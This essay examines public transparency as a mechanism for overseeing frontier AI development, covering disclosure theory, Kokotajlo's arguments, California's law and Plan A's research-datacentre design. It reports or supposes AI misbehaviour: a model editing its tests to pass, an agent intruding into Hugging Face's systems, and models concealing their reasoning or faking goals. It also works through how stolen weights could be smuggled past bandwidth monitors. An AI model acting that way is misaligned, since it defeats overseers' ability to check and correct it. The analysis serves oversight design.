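# Public visibility of AI development work as a mechanism for oversight

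## What public visibility is and what oversight needs

Public visibility of AI development means that anyone can observe how developers build AI models, or inspect records of that work, without the developer choosing each item. Advocates propose it as a form of oversight in which frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable models of their time, would work in the open, and outsiders who saw something dangerous or dishonest could press them to correct it. Some proposals would only require developers to publish more documents, while others would open code, experiments and internal discussions to everyone. The most complete proposal is total research transparency, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, put forward in July 2026 as part of a plan for AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superhuman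 AI until 2040.

The proposals respond to gaps in what the public knows about AI development. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found that the public lacks information about how developers acquire data, secure their systems and test models before release, and about what the models do once people use them. Following the principle of "trust but verify", it recommended combining publication by developers with checks by independent evaluators and legal protection for employees who report what developers leave out.

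### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a large network of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

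Before paying to train a large model, researchers run small experiments, training many cheap models to compare, say, two ways of mixing the data or two network designs. These experiments leave behind code, settings files, tables of results and long chat threads about which idea deserves more computing power. Meanwhile, other staff gather text, images and audio and remove duplicates and harmful material. Their filtering scripts and source lists record what went into the training data.

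The main training run, the computation in which the model learns from data, comes next. Bengio and colleagues write that pre-training, its first and largest part, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The software logs the run as it goes. The most familiar record is the loss curve, a graph of how badly the model predicts its data, which falls as training proceeds and may jump when something goes wrong. The software also saves checkpoints, intermediate states from which engineers can restart after a failure. Checkpoints contain the model's weights, so publishing one would give the model away, while publishing a loss curve would not.

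In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, then test it and repeat until they are satisfied with the results. This stage leaves behind test scores, ratings from human workers, transcripts of the model's attempts, and the rules used to assign rewards. The transcripts can include the chain of thought, which is text that many models now produce to reason before they answer or act.

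Developers can use a model inside the company, often before any public release and sometimes without one. This is called internal deployment. Usage logs, access permissions and the code the model writes all record this stage, and they are stored on the company's own systems. For outside customers, developers add filters and connect the model to tools, then collect feedback and fix problems that testing missed.

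Computers log most of their own activity during AI development, but human decisions are recorded less thoroughly. A decision to shorten a safety test may appear only in a chat message or a line in a meeting note, or nowhere if two managers agreed on it in person. The public could therefore have access to every log and still not learn of the decision.

### Disclosure, visibility, accountability and oversight

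Suppose that a model, halfway through post-training, starts to pass its programming tests by editing the tests.

If the developer mentions the cheating two months later in a paragraph it wrote itself, that is disclosure, because the developer chose what to release and how to word it. Public visibility means that the transcripts go to a public server as the run produces them, so anyone who reads them can find the cheating, including cheating that the developer has not noticed or would rather not discuss.

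Accountability means that one party must explain its conduct to another and face consequences if the explanation fails. A regulator holds a developer accountable when it summons the developer after a model's release and fines it. Oversight means watching an activity with the ability to judge it against a standard and to correct or stop it. For example, someone overseeing a training run might notice that the model has edited its tests, apply a rule about what counts as passing, and pause the run or change the reward before the behavior becomes a habit. Oversight can happen before any damage is done, while accountability may come only afterward. Disclosure and visibility concern what people know, but neither gives them the power to act on it.

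In *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of American laws that require organisations to publish information, Fung, Graham and Weil make a similar distinction from the regulated firm's point of view. Managers know whether they have complied with a safety standard enforced by inspectors. Under a duty to publish, they get only an ambiguous signal from how customers, investors or neighbours use the information. Those people may not act on it, and the firm may not change its behaviour either.

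### Bentham and Brandeis

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) was an early and thorough advocate of openness in government. He wrote in *On Publicity* that secrecy "is an instrument of conspiracy" and that a regular government should not adopt it as a system. His later constitutional writings described the audience for this openness, which he called the Public Opinion Tribunal. Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* explains that the tribunal was a useful fiction with no organisation or fixed membership. It consisted of anyone in the world, citizen or not, who took an interest in what officials did, and its only immediate weapon was publicity.

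Bentham also wanted officials to have a legal duty to produce the information that the tribunal needed, and electors to have the power to dismiss them and order their trial. The onlookers had visibility, and the vote added accountability. *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), an article on Bentham's view of political trust, describes the attitude he recommended as sober distrust of public authorities in general, with trust only for those who had proved worthy of it. Onlookers therefore had to judge continuously which authorities deserved trust.

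Bentham's best-known design works differently. His *Panopticon, or, the Inspection-House*, a set of letters written in the 1780s and published in 1791, describes a circular prison that his brother Samuel had devised, with cells around the edge and an inspector's lodge in the middle. Blinds on the lodge windows let the inspector see out but keep the prisoners from seeing whether anyone is inside. Nobody can watch every cell all the time, so the design depends on each prisoner always having reason to believe that the inspector might be looking. Bentham thought the plan would also suit factories, hospitals and schools. Of the people in the building, only the inspector and the keepers see everything, and they also have the power to punish.

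The slogan "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants" comes from *Other People's Money* by the American lawyer Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, in a chapter that appeared in *Harper's Weekly* in December 1913. Brandeis was writing about the commissions that investment bankers took for selling shares and bonds. He thought that filing the figures with an official would achieve almost nothing, and partly blamed that arrangement for the failure of an earlier British law. He wanted the figures printed in "good, large type" in every notice and letter that invited people to buy, so that investors who saw an excessive commission could refuse.

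Brandeis supported his claim that investors would refuse to buy by pointing to London in the spring of 1913, when the public took only about 10 per cent of nine securities issues worth nearly $136 million. The evidence is weak because it rests on one newspaper's account of investors' motives, and Brandeis granted that money was tight. His reasoning is more careful than the sunlight slogan, though, because it explains that publicity would discipline bankers through readers' ability to withhold their money. *The Mixed Blessings of Financial Transparency* argues that the slogan became detached from its original context and made balanced analysis of openness harder.

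### Four choices that every scheme makes

Design details, such as the use of large type, mostly determine what a disclosure scheme can achieve. Fung, Graham and Weil list five things that a disclosure law has to fix: its purpose, who must disclose, what they must disclose, in what form and by what channel, and how the government enforces it. Schemes for AI development differ mainly in four choices.

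The first choice is what to show. A scheme can show results, such as test scores and incident counts; the process, through code, logs and records of decisions; or people, through their screens, messages and meetings. Results are the quickest to read, but how much they reveal depends on the measure. American factories must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, but need not report how toxic the chemicals are or how they might reach people nearby. Fung, Graham and Weil add that reported pollution sometimes fell suddenly because companies had changed how they estimated it. Watching people might reveal decisions made in conversation that no log records, but it would intrude on their privacy.

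A scheme also needs an audience, which might be everyone, a group of accredited researchers, a regulator, or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access to its systems and staff). Disclosure laws mostly name only "the public", so people decide for themselves whether to use what is disclosed. Advocacy groups and analysts often read it on behalf of everyone else. The writer David Brin wants citizens to also be able to observe those who observe them.

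Timing matters because AI development moves quickly. *Full Disclosure* argues that, in principle, the frequency of updates should match the pace of change in what the policy covers. A pre-training run can be over in weeks, so a quarterly report may describe one that began and ended since the last report. The report would still be soon enough for accountability, but it would come too late for anyone to pause the run.

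Last, the way material is selected distinguishes disclosure from visibility. The developer may select it, a statute may fix a list in advance, or records may be released automatically. Under filtered transparency, auditors see the work and the public sees redacted reports, so the public depends on the auditors' selection as well as the developer's honesty with the auditors. Even automatic release leaves some room for choice, because somebody decides which systems feed the public record, and staff can move a sensitive discussion to a system that does not.

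### The oversight chain

Between a fact inside a developer and a correction lie six steps. In the case of the edited tests they run as follows.

1. Exposure: the transcripts in which the model edits its tests are open to someone outside the developer.
2. Accuracy: the transcripts are genuine, and none of the telling ones is missing.
3. Attention: somebody opens those particular transcripts, among perhaps millions.
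4. Interpretation: the reader recognises that the model is cheating and not repairing a faulty test.
5. Judgment: the reader compares the conduct with a standard and concludes that training should not go on in this way.
6. Response: someone with authority or leverage gets the developer to fix the reward or stop the run.

The later steps follow what Fung, Graham and Weil call the "action cycle", which they use to analyse eight American disclosure policies. An organisation releases information. Users take it in, weigh it and change what they do. The organisation notices the change, weighs it and alters its conduct. A policy can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. One of their examples is a shopper who reads the nutrition label on a packet of cookies and switches to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat. The switch does nothing to reduce heart disease, which was the reason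 for having labels.

In Los Angeles County, posting restaurant grades seems to have changed what both customers and restaurants do. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to display a hygiene grade from A to C in the window. A public inspector determines the grade, so its accuracy does not depend on the restaurant's word. Passers-by see it while choosing where to eat and can go somewhere else. Early research found that restaurants with good grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Labels on hazardous chemicals in workplaces had little effect by comparison. Fung, Graham and Weil attribute this partly to the difficulty of acting on the labels, since many workers found it daunting to change jobs or persuade a manager to buy different chemicals.

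The chain fails if any one of its six steps fails, because each step works only on what the previous one passes along. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If any step never succeeds, that probability is zero, however reliable the others are. Extra observers can strengthen attention and interpretation, since one competent reader among thousands may be enough, but they cannot supply a response where nobody has the power to make one.

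The links depend on each other, which mostly makes matters worse. *Full Disclosure* points out that people who believe they have few meaningful choices tend to ignore information, so when observers cannot respond at the end of the chain, they also pay less attention in the middle of it. AI observers also cannot protect themselves by switching, as diners can when they avoid a dirty kitchen, because a person who fears that a model could cause a catastrophe gains nothing by using a competitor's.

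### Three imagined laboratories

A laboratory could stream every screen and every meeting to the public without giving the public any power to stop its work. If it had a thousand employees working eight hours a day, it would produce 8,000 hours of screen footage daily, which would take one full-time viewer about four years to watch. The footage would also miss a good deal, because a training run happens on chips in a data centre, and screens show only the parts of it that staff look up.

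Even so, this laboratory has about as much public visibility as anyone could ask for, but no oversight. A viewer who heard the staff agree to ignore the edited tests, and understood exactly what that meant, could only complain. Complaints sometimes work. Customers may leave, and employees may behave better on camera. But the laboratory decides whether to yield to such pressure, and a determined one will not. If a regulator could halt a run based on what viewers reported, the same stream would become part of a system of oversight.

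A laboratory that publishes only a polished quarterly report practises disclosure, which provides neither visibility nor oversight. Companies also write their own accounts, but investors can put some trust in them because the law fixes their format and punishes inaccuracy with substantial civil and criminal penalties. Even these accounts show signs of polishing. Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, whose research Fung, Graham and Weil cite, examined quarterly results and found far more reports of exactly zero earnings than they expected, and many small profits but hardly any small losses. Comparable penalties would make the laboratory accountable for false statements in its report but would not show anyone what it had left out.

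A laboratory that shows everything to a single inspector who can halt the work has no public visibility, but it does have oversight if the inspector has a standard to apply. Without a standard, the inspector can halt the work but has no settled basis for deciding when to. All six links depend on this one person. If the inspector lacks the time, skill or independence, oversight fails, and people outside the laboratory can't distinguish an inspector who has found nothing wrong from one who has stopped looking.

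Bentham faced the same problem in his inspection house, and quoted the old question of who will guard the guards. He answered it partly through the building's design, which let the head keeper watch the under-keepers as easily as the prisoners. To oversee the head keeper, he relied on the public. The house would be open to visitors, who might come to see a relative or just out of curiosity, and who would serve as "witnesses and judges" if the head keeper betrayed his trust. A similar arrangement for an inspected AI laboratory would make public what the inspector examined, which standard applied, and what the inspector decided. The laboratory would not have to publish its weights or code.

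## The arguments for overseeing AI development by making it public

People who want public visibility have to explain what a wider audience would add, because a single inspector with the power to halt a laboratory can oversee it without publishing any of its code. They make five main arguments, about finding errors, deterring misconduct, slowing the race between developers, preventing concentrations of power, and respecting the consent of people at risk. These arguments depend on different amounts of openness. Telling people what a new model can do might be enough for the argument about consent, but the argument about racing depends on developers revealing their methods too.

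### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, combined several of these arguments in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one before the decade ends.

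Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before its developer announces it, though he gives no data. He expects companies to keep AGI secret for longer, because their leaders would fear that disclosure would cause a public backlash, spur competitors or bring orders to stop. Companies would also need fewer human researchers, so there would be fewer people who might leak the secret. He notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress partly for fear that it would lose its funding.

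Under such secrecy, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo worries most about systems that try to hide their faults, because one such failure could be catastrophic once a very capable system has wide access. He thinks the most likely outcome is superhuman AI with the wrong goals, run by people who believe its goals are right. Even if the goals were right, those few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

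He used to oppose openness because he expected it to intensify the race, but he concluded that competitors would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out by spying, much as the Soviet Union learned of the atomic bomb project. He now wants the public to know what the newest systems can do and to be able to criticise the people making decisions about them, while the weights stay secret. Companies would publish their internal test scores once their models reached certain benchmarks. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, and let employees criticise the company's safety claims publicly without vetting.

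Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking those claims and studying the models, but the range is so wide that the estimate is little more than a guess. He also concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, so his proposal would mainly improve the information and criticism they receive.

### Finding errors

1. Frontier development involves mistakes that could cause serious harm.
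2. Insiders miss some of these mistakes, because few people see the evidence and most of them have a stake in the company's success.
3. Outsiders who saw the same evidence would catch some of the mistakes that insiders miss.
4. Developers or governments would correct the mistakes that outsiders found.
5. Therefore, making development public would leave fewer serious mistakes uncorrected.

Kokotajlo defended the second premise in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said that people in a company fighting to beat its competitors tend to rationalise whatever conclusions help it win. At OpenAI, he and his colleagues used to argue in the cafeteria about whether training might produce a model that only pretended to have the intended goals. Some took the possibility seriously and others dismissed it, but academics could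 not join in. He expects that a small team will one day see a warning sign and simply train the behaviour away, which might teach the model to hide it.

Insiders do sometimes speak up. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. This is evidence against the idea that a financial stake keeps staff quiet. But the letter was about the direction of the whole industry, and someone could sign it and still overlook a fault in a model their own team was about to ship.

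Some evidence also supports the third premise. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a task. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Hugging Face detected the intrusion several days before OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible. But Hugging Face was the victim and did not need OpenAI's logs to notice the break-in, so the case is only weak evidence of how well outsiders would read a developer's records.

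A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, gives more relevant evidence in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to send companies questions with an obvious connection to that risk. It could not ask them to describe their training process in detail, so it had little chance of discovering problems it had not already thought of. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers. Once the companies had finished their redactions, more people could join the discussion, and many new considerations came up. This is one organisation's recollection, but it describes outsiders adding considerations that a small group had missed.

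Publicity might also discourage insiders from looking for errors. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* concedes that companies might avoid research on their models' misbehaviour if they could not hide embarrassing results. The plan proposes total research transparency, which partly solves this problem by letting outsiders buy computing time and run the tests themselves. A law that only required companies to publish their test results would not give outsiders this access, and could reward a company for not testing.

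### Deterring misconduct

1. People at a developer can sometimes gain by breaking a rule or a promise.
2. They are less likely to do so if they expect others to find out and make them pay for it.
3. Public visibility makes it more likely that others will find out.
4. Therefore, public visibility reduces misconduct.

Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking a rule and loses *L* if it is caught, which happens with probability *p*. On average, the company benefits from breaking the rule if *G* is greater than *pL*. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 50, any chance of detection above one in five is enough to deter a company that calculates this way. If the company loses nothing when it is caught, even certain detection won't deter it.

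The AI Futures Project argues that public logs would make detection both more likely and harder to predict. A company planning a forbidden training run might hope to outwit a few overworked government auditors, but it would have much more trouble guessing every analysis that the public might run.

Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 suggests that public exposure can change a company's conduct. His exit paperwork included a secret clause against disparaging the company, and he stood to lose equity worth millions of dollars if he did not sign. He refused and talked about it, the press covered the story, and OpenAI changed its policy and let him keep the equity. But this depended on an employee willing to give up most of his wealth, and a company can try to avoid hiring or keeping such people.

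Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, raised this problem with whistleblower protections. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was also a guest, replied that he was betting that perhaps 250 people at these companies really matter, and that many of them are probably honest and too valuable to lose. Kokotajlo thought it quite possible that companies would push such people out of important decisions.

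Deterrence also does not prevent accidents. The METR staff member notes that many companies say they do not intend to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, since a model might learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. But several companies have reported training on chains of thought by accident. Fear of exposure could not have prevented this, because the engineers did not know they were doing it, though public logs might have helped someone notice sooner.

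### Removing the reason to race

1. Developers rush, and accept risks to safety, largely because a new method gives them a lead over competitors.
2. A method that competitors can see at once gives no lead.
3. Therefore, if all methods were public, developers would have much less reason to rush.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of "neuralese", model reasoning that takes place in internal numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers value the readable chain of thought because people and monitoring software can check it for signs of trouble. Neuralese might make models more capable, but it would remove or weaken this check. Each company still has a reason to work on it, in case another company develops it first.

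Some invented numbers illustrate the incentive. Suppose a company gains 10 from being the only one with neuralese, all taken from a competitor, and loses 3 from using it because its models become harder to monitor. If methods are secret, each company does better by developing neuralese, whatever the other does. It gets 7 rather than 0 if the competitor abstains, and −3 rather than −10 if the competitor develops it. Both companies therefore develop it and end up with −3. If methods are public, a company that develops neuralese can expect the other to copy it immediately. That would remove its lead and leave it with −3, so it does better by not starting.

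This result depends on the whole benefit coming at the competitor's expense. If neuralese also made models useful enough to bring each company new business worth 5, each would gain 2 even if both adopted it openly. Public visibility therefore removes the incentive to develop a method just to get ahead, but companies would still have reason to develop one that is profitable even when everyone has it.

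Evidence from current practice is inconclusive. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told METR that they did not use neuralese architectures. The companies may have avoided these for safety reasons or because they had not found a version worth using. Either way, they did so without total research transparency, and outsiders have only their word for it. Models can also become harder to monitor in other ways. According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), OpenAI disclosed when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its thinking. OpenAI released it anyway, so disclosure evidently did not remove the incentive to release.

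Séb Krier, a critic who works for an AI company, objects that forced disclosure would damage the incentive to invent new methods. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), which defends a larger plan that includes total research transparency, calls this damage "a feature, not a bug". It argues for slowing the discovery of new methods because nobody can undo a discovery, and secret projects may get hold of it. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already want AI progress to slow down. Krier also cites research suggesting that methods have become less important relative to computing power. If so, companies could keep racing by buying more chips. Ball does not want everything inside OpenAI to become public either, partly because he thinks it would spoil companies' incentives.

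Companies might also hide their best work, as they have ignored milder duties than this one. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz report in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that by March, OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the summaries of training data that European law requires. Plan A relies on the United States and China to monitor large collections of chips, so a secret project would have much less computing power. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's defenders put the chance that such a project would match top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%. They put the chance that the international agreement would collapse or seriously weaken by then at about 50%, which seems the bigger problem. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, supports the transparency proposal provided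 governments can suppress secret projects, and notes that the estimates depend on uncertain guesses about how much computing power such a project would need.

### Preventing hidden agendas

1. Whoever trains a model can train it to serve an aim that its users do not know about.
2. If much of society depended on such models, the people who chose the hidden aim could gain great power over everyone else.
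3. A hidden aim is harder to keep secret if the record of training is public.
4. Therefore, public training makes this route to power less likely to succeed.

Kokotajlo's example of a hidden instruction comes from Google's Gemini, which was instructed to put racially diverse people in pictures even when users did not want this, leading to some very odd images and a scandal. He finds the prospect of AGI with hidden instructions terrifying, because everyone might be taking advice from systems whose real instructions only a few people knew. Users discovered the Gemini instruction from the pictures alone, without access to Google's records. Public training records would be more useful for detecting an aim that rarely affected what users saw, such as loyalty to a particular person in a political crisis.

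Whether anyone would find such an aim in the records is disputed. Plan A says that training code and data are much easier to audit than weights, which are "an uninterpretable pile of numbers" for now. A commenter on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* disagreed and would rather have the weights, because researchers have more techniques for examining them. The commenter noted that companies already work hard to stop models from cheating by editing their tests, and the models still cheat. One author then conceded that, under the proposal, most of the training data would stay in a closed database that only AI systems could audit. The weights would also stay secret, so the public could directly inspect nearly all the code but only some of the training data.

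A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* also raised a political objection to the conclusion, arguing that power will belong to whoever chooses the system's goals, which means the developers or, if they tell the government, the US president. Publicity alone would not change who makes that choice. The AI Futures Project's best reply is that, besides informing people, open methods would help other companies and countries catch up, so that no single group controlled all the leading models.

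Krier worries that the monitoring needed to make AI development public would give governments tools of repression. The plan's answer is that the US government can already look inside data centres if it wants to, and that publication would let everyone else see what the government sees. This addresses secret surveillance better than open abuse of the government's new powers.

### Consent to risk

1. Nobody should expose people to a serious risk without giving them a chance to accept or refuse it.
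2. People cannot meaningfully accept or refuse a risk that they do not know about.
3. Frontier AI development exposes the public to serious risks, and developers hold much of the relevant knowledge.
4. Therefore, developers owe the public that knowledge.

The argument that people have a right to know is the only one of the five that would still apply if publicity never caught an error or deterred anyone. A patient has a right to hear about the dangers of an operation even if the surgeon has judged them perfectly. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Ball and Kokotajlo, Time, 2024) argues that citizens cannot deliberate about AI policy without knowing what companies are building, and that people have a basic democratic right to know what goals and principles developers train powerful systems to follow.

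The first premise is too strong if it means that each person must consent. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. Learning about a dangerous model also doesn't let someone opt out of its risks the way a patient can refuse an operation. Defenders of the argument can reply that people accept or refuse such risks collectively, through laws and elections, and that voters need information to do this. This version is more plausible, but it justifies less disclosure. Voters need to know what a model can do, what could go wrong and how confident the developer is, not the training code, just as patients don't need to learn surgical technique.

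### The four measures of 2024

Ball and Kokotajlo's proposals were modest in this way. Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, and Ball had criticised it. Ball wanted developers mostly to govern themselves for the next few years, while Kokotajlo wanted the government to take over more of their decisions. But they agreed on four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require.

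The first proposal was that developers should tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, without saying how they achieved it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, does not require this. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must send a state office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that these summaries are confidential. If Kokotajlo's estimate of three to nine months is right, the state might receive one to three of them before the public heard about a new capability. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require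 firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) describes a related proposal from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. As of October, it was still a proposal.

The second measure was to publish the documents that set out how a model should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published theirs when Ball and Kokotajlo wrote. The California act's main obligations do not include publishing these documents, so developers there can still choose whether to do so.

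The third was to publish safety cases, which explain why a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Ball and Kokotajlo would have allowed redactions and did not propose that regulators approve the safety cases, because they mainly wanted scientists and the public to be able to respond. California has adopted part of this by requiring large developers to publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new model, a report that summarises its abilities, its limits and the results of safety assessments. Unlike a safety case, the report need not explain why those results show that the model is safe.

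Whistleblower protection, the fourth measure, has done best. The act forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who report catastrophic risks, and those employees can sue. Developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

Proposals in Washington now go beyond disclosure. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that three bills before Congress would create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The 2024 measures included no power to stop a model. The White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

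### Where each argument depends on the oversight chain

The error-finding argument assumes that somebody outside the company will open the right transcript and recognise the fault in it. The deterrence argument assumes that somebody will act on what is exposed, since a manager who expects exposure but no penalty has little to fear.

The argument about racing depends on almost all development work being public, because keeping one important method secret would give a developer back its lead. The argument about hidden agendas depends on the public records being accurate, but a developer that wanted to conceal a model's real aim would start by removing or disguising the records that showed it.

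People who know about a risk and can respond to it may still disagree about whether to accept it, so consent also requires a way to settle the question and enforce the answer. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A on this point. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that everyone notices quickly because the research is public. A "frantic conversation" follows about whether to allow the work to continue, but the plan provides no procedure for governments that cannot agree.

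## Total research transparency, the most complete proposal

Total research transparency is part of Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. In an 80,000 Hours interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo placed it second among the plan's four principles, after buying time.

The two governments would first have to control the supply of AI chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how they might do this. Only a few companies design these chips and a few factories make them, so the governments would order both to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to sites that both countries can inspect. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

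The project then looked for ways to handle information that would meet three requirements. Each government must be able to check the other's compliance without trusting it. Model weights must be safe from thieves with a state's resources. The public must keep its access to the newest models, because the project thinks people learn much more from using a model than from reading its test scores.

### Where the information would go

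Plan A separates research datacentres, where companies train models and run experiments, from inference datacentres, which run models for customers. Customers can send any request to an inference datacentre, but only verified outputs from approved models can leave. Technology companies still own and operate the computers in research datacentres, on campuses they share with competitors. American and Chinese auditors use monitoring devices to make sure that every company logs its activity there.

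Suppose a researcher on one of these campuses tries a new reward for passing programming tests. The code, the prompts and the model's chain of thought go into the transparent internal database. People working inside the campus's security boundary can read it directly, and everyone else has to request material from it. The weights go into the opaque internal database, along with much of the training data, some settings, and the activations, which are the numbers the model's units produce as it runs. No human, including the company's own staff, can look inside this database.

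Anyone in the world can read the transparent public database. It records all information that enters or leaves the research datacentre, including what the researcher did on the cluster and what members of the public asked to see. Someone might request the reward code, or pay an AI system on the campus to read the internal records and report how often models edited their tests that month.

The plan limits outgoing data to about 1 megabyte a second, and a continuous auction decides whose request goes first. Everything the winning bidder takes out also goes into the free public copy, so bidders pay to choose what comes out without getting exclusive access to it. A safety group could learn a great deal from requests that rival developers had paid for. But each group would have a reason to wait for someone else to pay, and the richest bidders would have the most influence over what the public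 saw first.

Members of the public can also buy computing time in the research datacentres and run experiments there with the same access as company researchers. A critic who suspected that the new reward had taught the model to cheat could test checkpoints from before and after the change, without removing either from the datacentre. This is more useful than reading the logs, because the critic could test explanations that the company had not considered. But the critic would have to pay for the experiments, and equal access does not make large ones affordable.

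AI systems that do AI research would have to run in the research datacentres, under tighter controls. Systems doing other dangerous work, such as designing robots or studying engineered pandemics, could run in inference datacentres if they kept full logs. Guards would physically carry these logs to the research datacentres for safety researchers to study. Companies could delete records of most other uses, but they could delete them completely only for models behind the frontier.

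### Keeping the weights inside

The limit on outgoing data relies on the difference in size between an idea and a trained model. A large program might take up 100 megabytes, which would leave the datacentre in under two minutes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If a thief could use the whole connection, the calculation would be:

1 megabyte a second × 86,400 seconds = 86.4 gigabytes a day

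2,000 gigabytes ÷ 86.4 gigabytes a day ≈ 23 days

Twenty-three days is long enough for guards to notice and cut the connection, but much shorter than the "decades" that Alexander gives for stealing weights over the network. Stealing a 2-terabyte file would take 20 years only at about 3 kilobytes a second, or 0.3% of the limit. The thief could also compress the file to half a byte per weight, with some loss of quality, which would reduce the 23 days to about six. If ten campuses each had a copy of the model and a separate limit of 1 megabyte a second, thieves could take a tenth of the uncompressed file from each and finish in just over two days.

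The limit therefore protects the weights only if monitors can recognise them in outgoing data. A copy of all outgoing data becomes public, so a thief could not send the file openly, but could hide small pieces of it in ordinary-looking code or reports. If the hidden pieces made up 1% of the traffic, the theft would take more than six years. Anyone who knew how to find the pieces, including the thief's customers, could then download them from the public copy for free.

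The weights could also leave the campus in other ways. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so guards would have to search everyone who left, as Alexander describes. The companies would need to send finished models to the inference datacentres over a much faster connection, so those datacentres would have to be as secure as the campus.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that devices to monitor traffic between a datacentre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the datacentre's upfront cost. Monitoring the much heavier traffic between machines inside would add roughly 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably have to rely on random samples. Inspectors could therefore enforce the outgoing limit more easily than they could confirm that the internal logs were complete.

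Current security may be a bigger problem. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* judged that most AI companies were at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and that only level 5 would stop the most capable states. It estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and massive investment. The AI Futures Project does not think stolen weights would necessarily make Plan A fail, but a theft would speed up covert projects and make misuse more likely.

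### Four levels of openness

The project compared total research transparency with three more restrictive arrangements. It also made rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak under the three of these four arrangements that allow research to continue. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods rather than gains from more chips.

| Arrangement | Who can examine the research | New training runs | Progress that leaks |
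|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, except for weights, much of the data and a few other secrets | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; the public sees redacted reports | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send information out | Yes | About 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody needs to, since inspectors only check that the research has stopped | No | Not applicable |

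Even total research transparency would not leak all progress, because some of it consists of better datasets, and many of these would stay in the opaque database. Filtered transparency would leak almost half, mainly because researchers remember their work when they go home. Someone who has worked on a new network design for a month can describe it from memory, even if they are searched at the door.

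Algorithmic security deals with this by keeping the researchers and auditors inside. Finished models could still go to the inference datacentres, but almost no other information could leave. People outside would have to trust the auditors' judgement without seeing their evidence. A ban would avoid the problem by stopping the research. In Plan A's scenario, the two countries ban the research for about six months in 2029, but the project fears that a long ban would be politically unstable.

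The project's members say they are not security experts and would like better forecasts. Suppose their guesses are right, new methods make training ten times cheaper over several years, and a covert project's costs fall by a factor of 10 raised to the power of the leaked share. Its training would then become about 4.7 times cheaper under total research transparency (10^0.67), 3.0 times under filtered transparency and 1.4 times under algorithmic security. On these assumptions, filtering would leave the covert project's training about 1.6 times more expensive than total transparency would, which is a fairly small benefit for hiding the research from the public.

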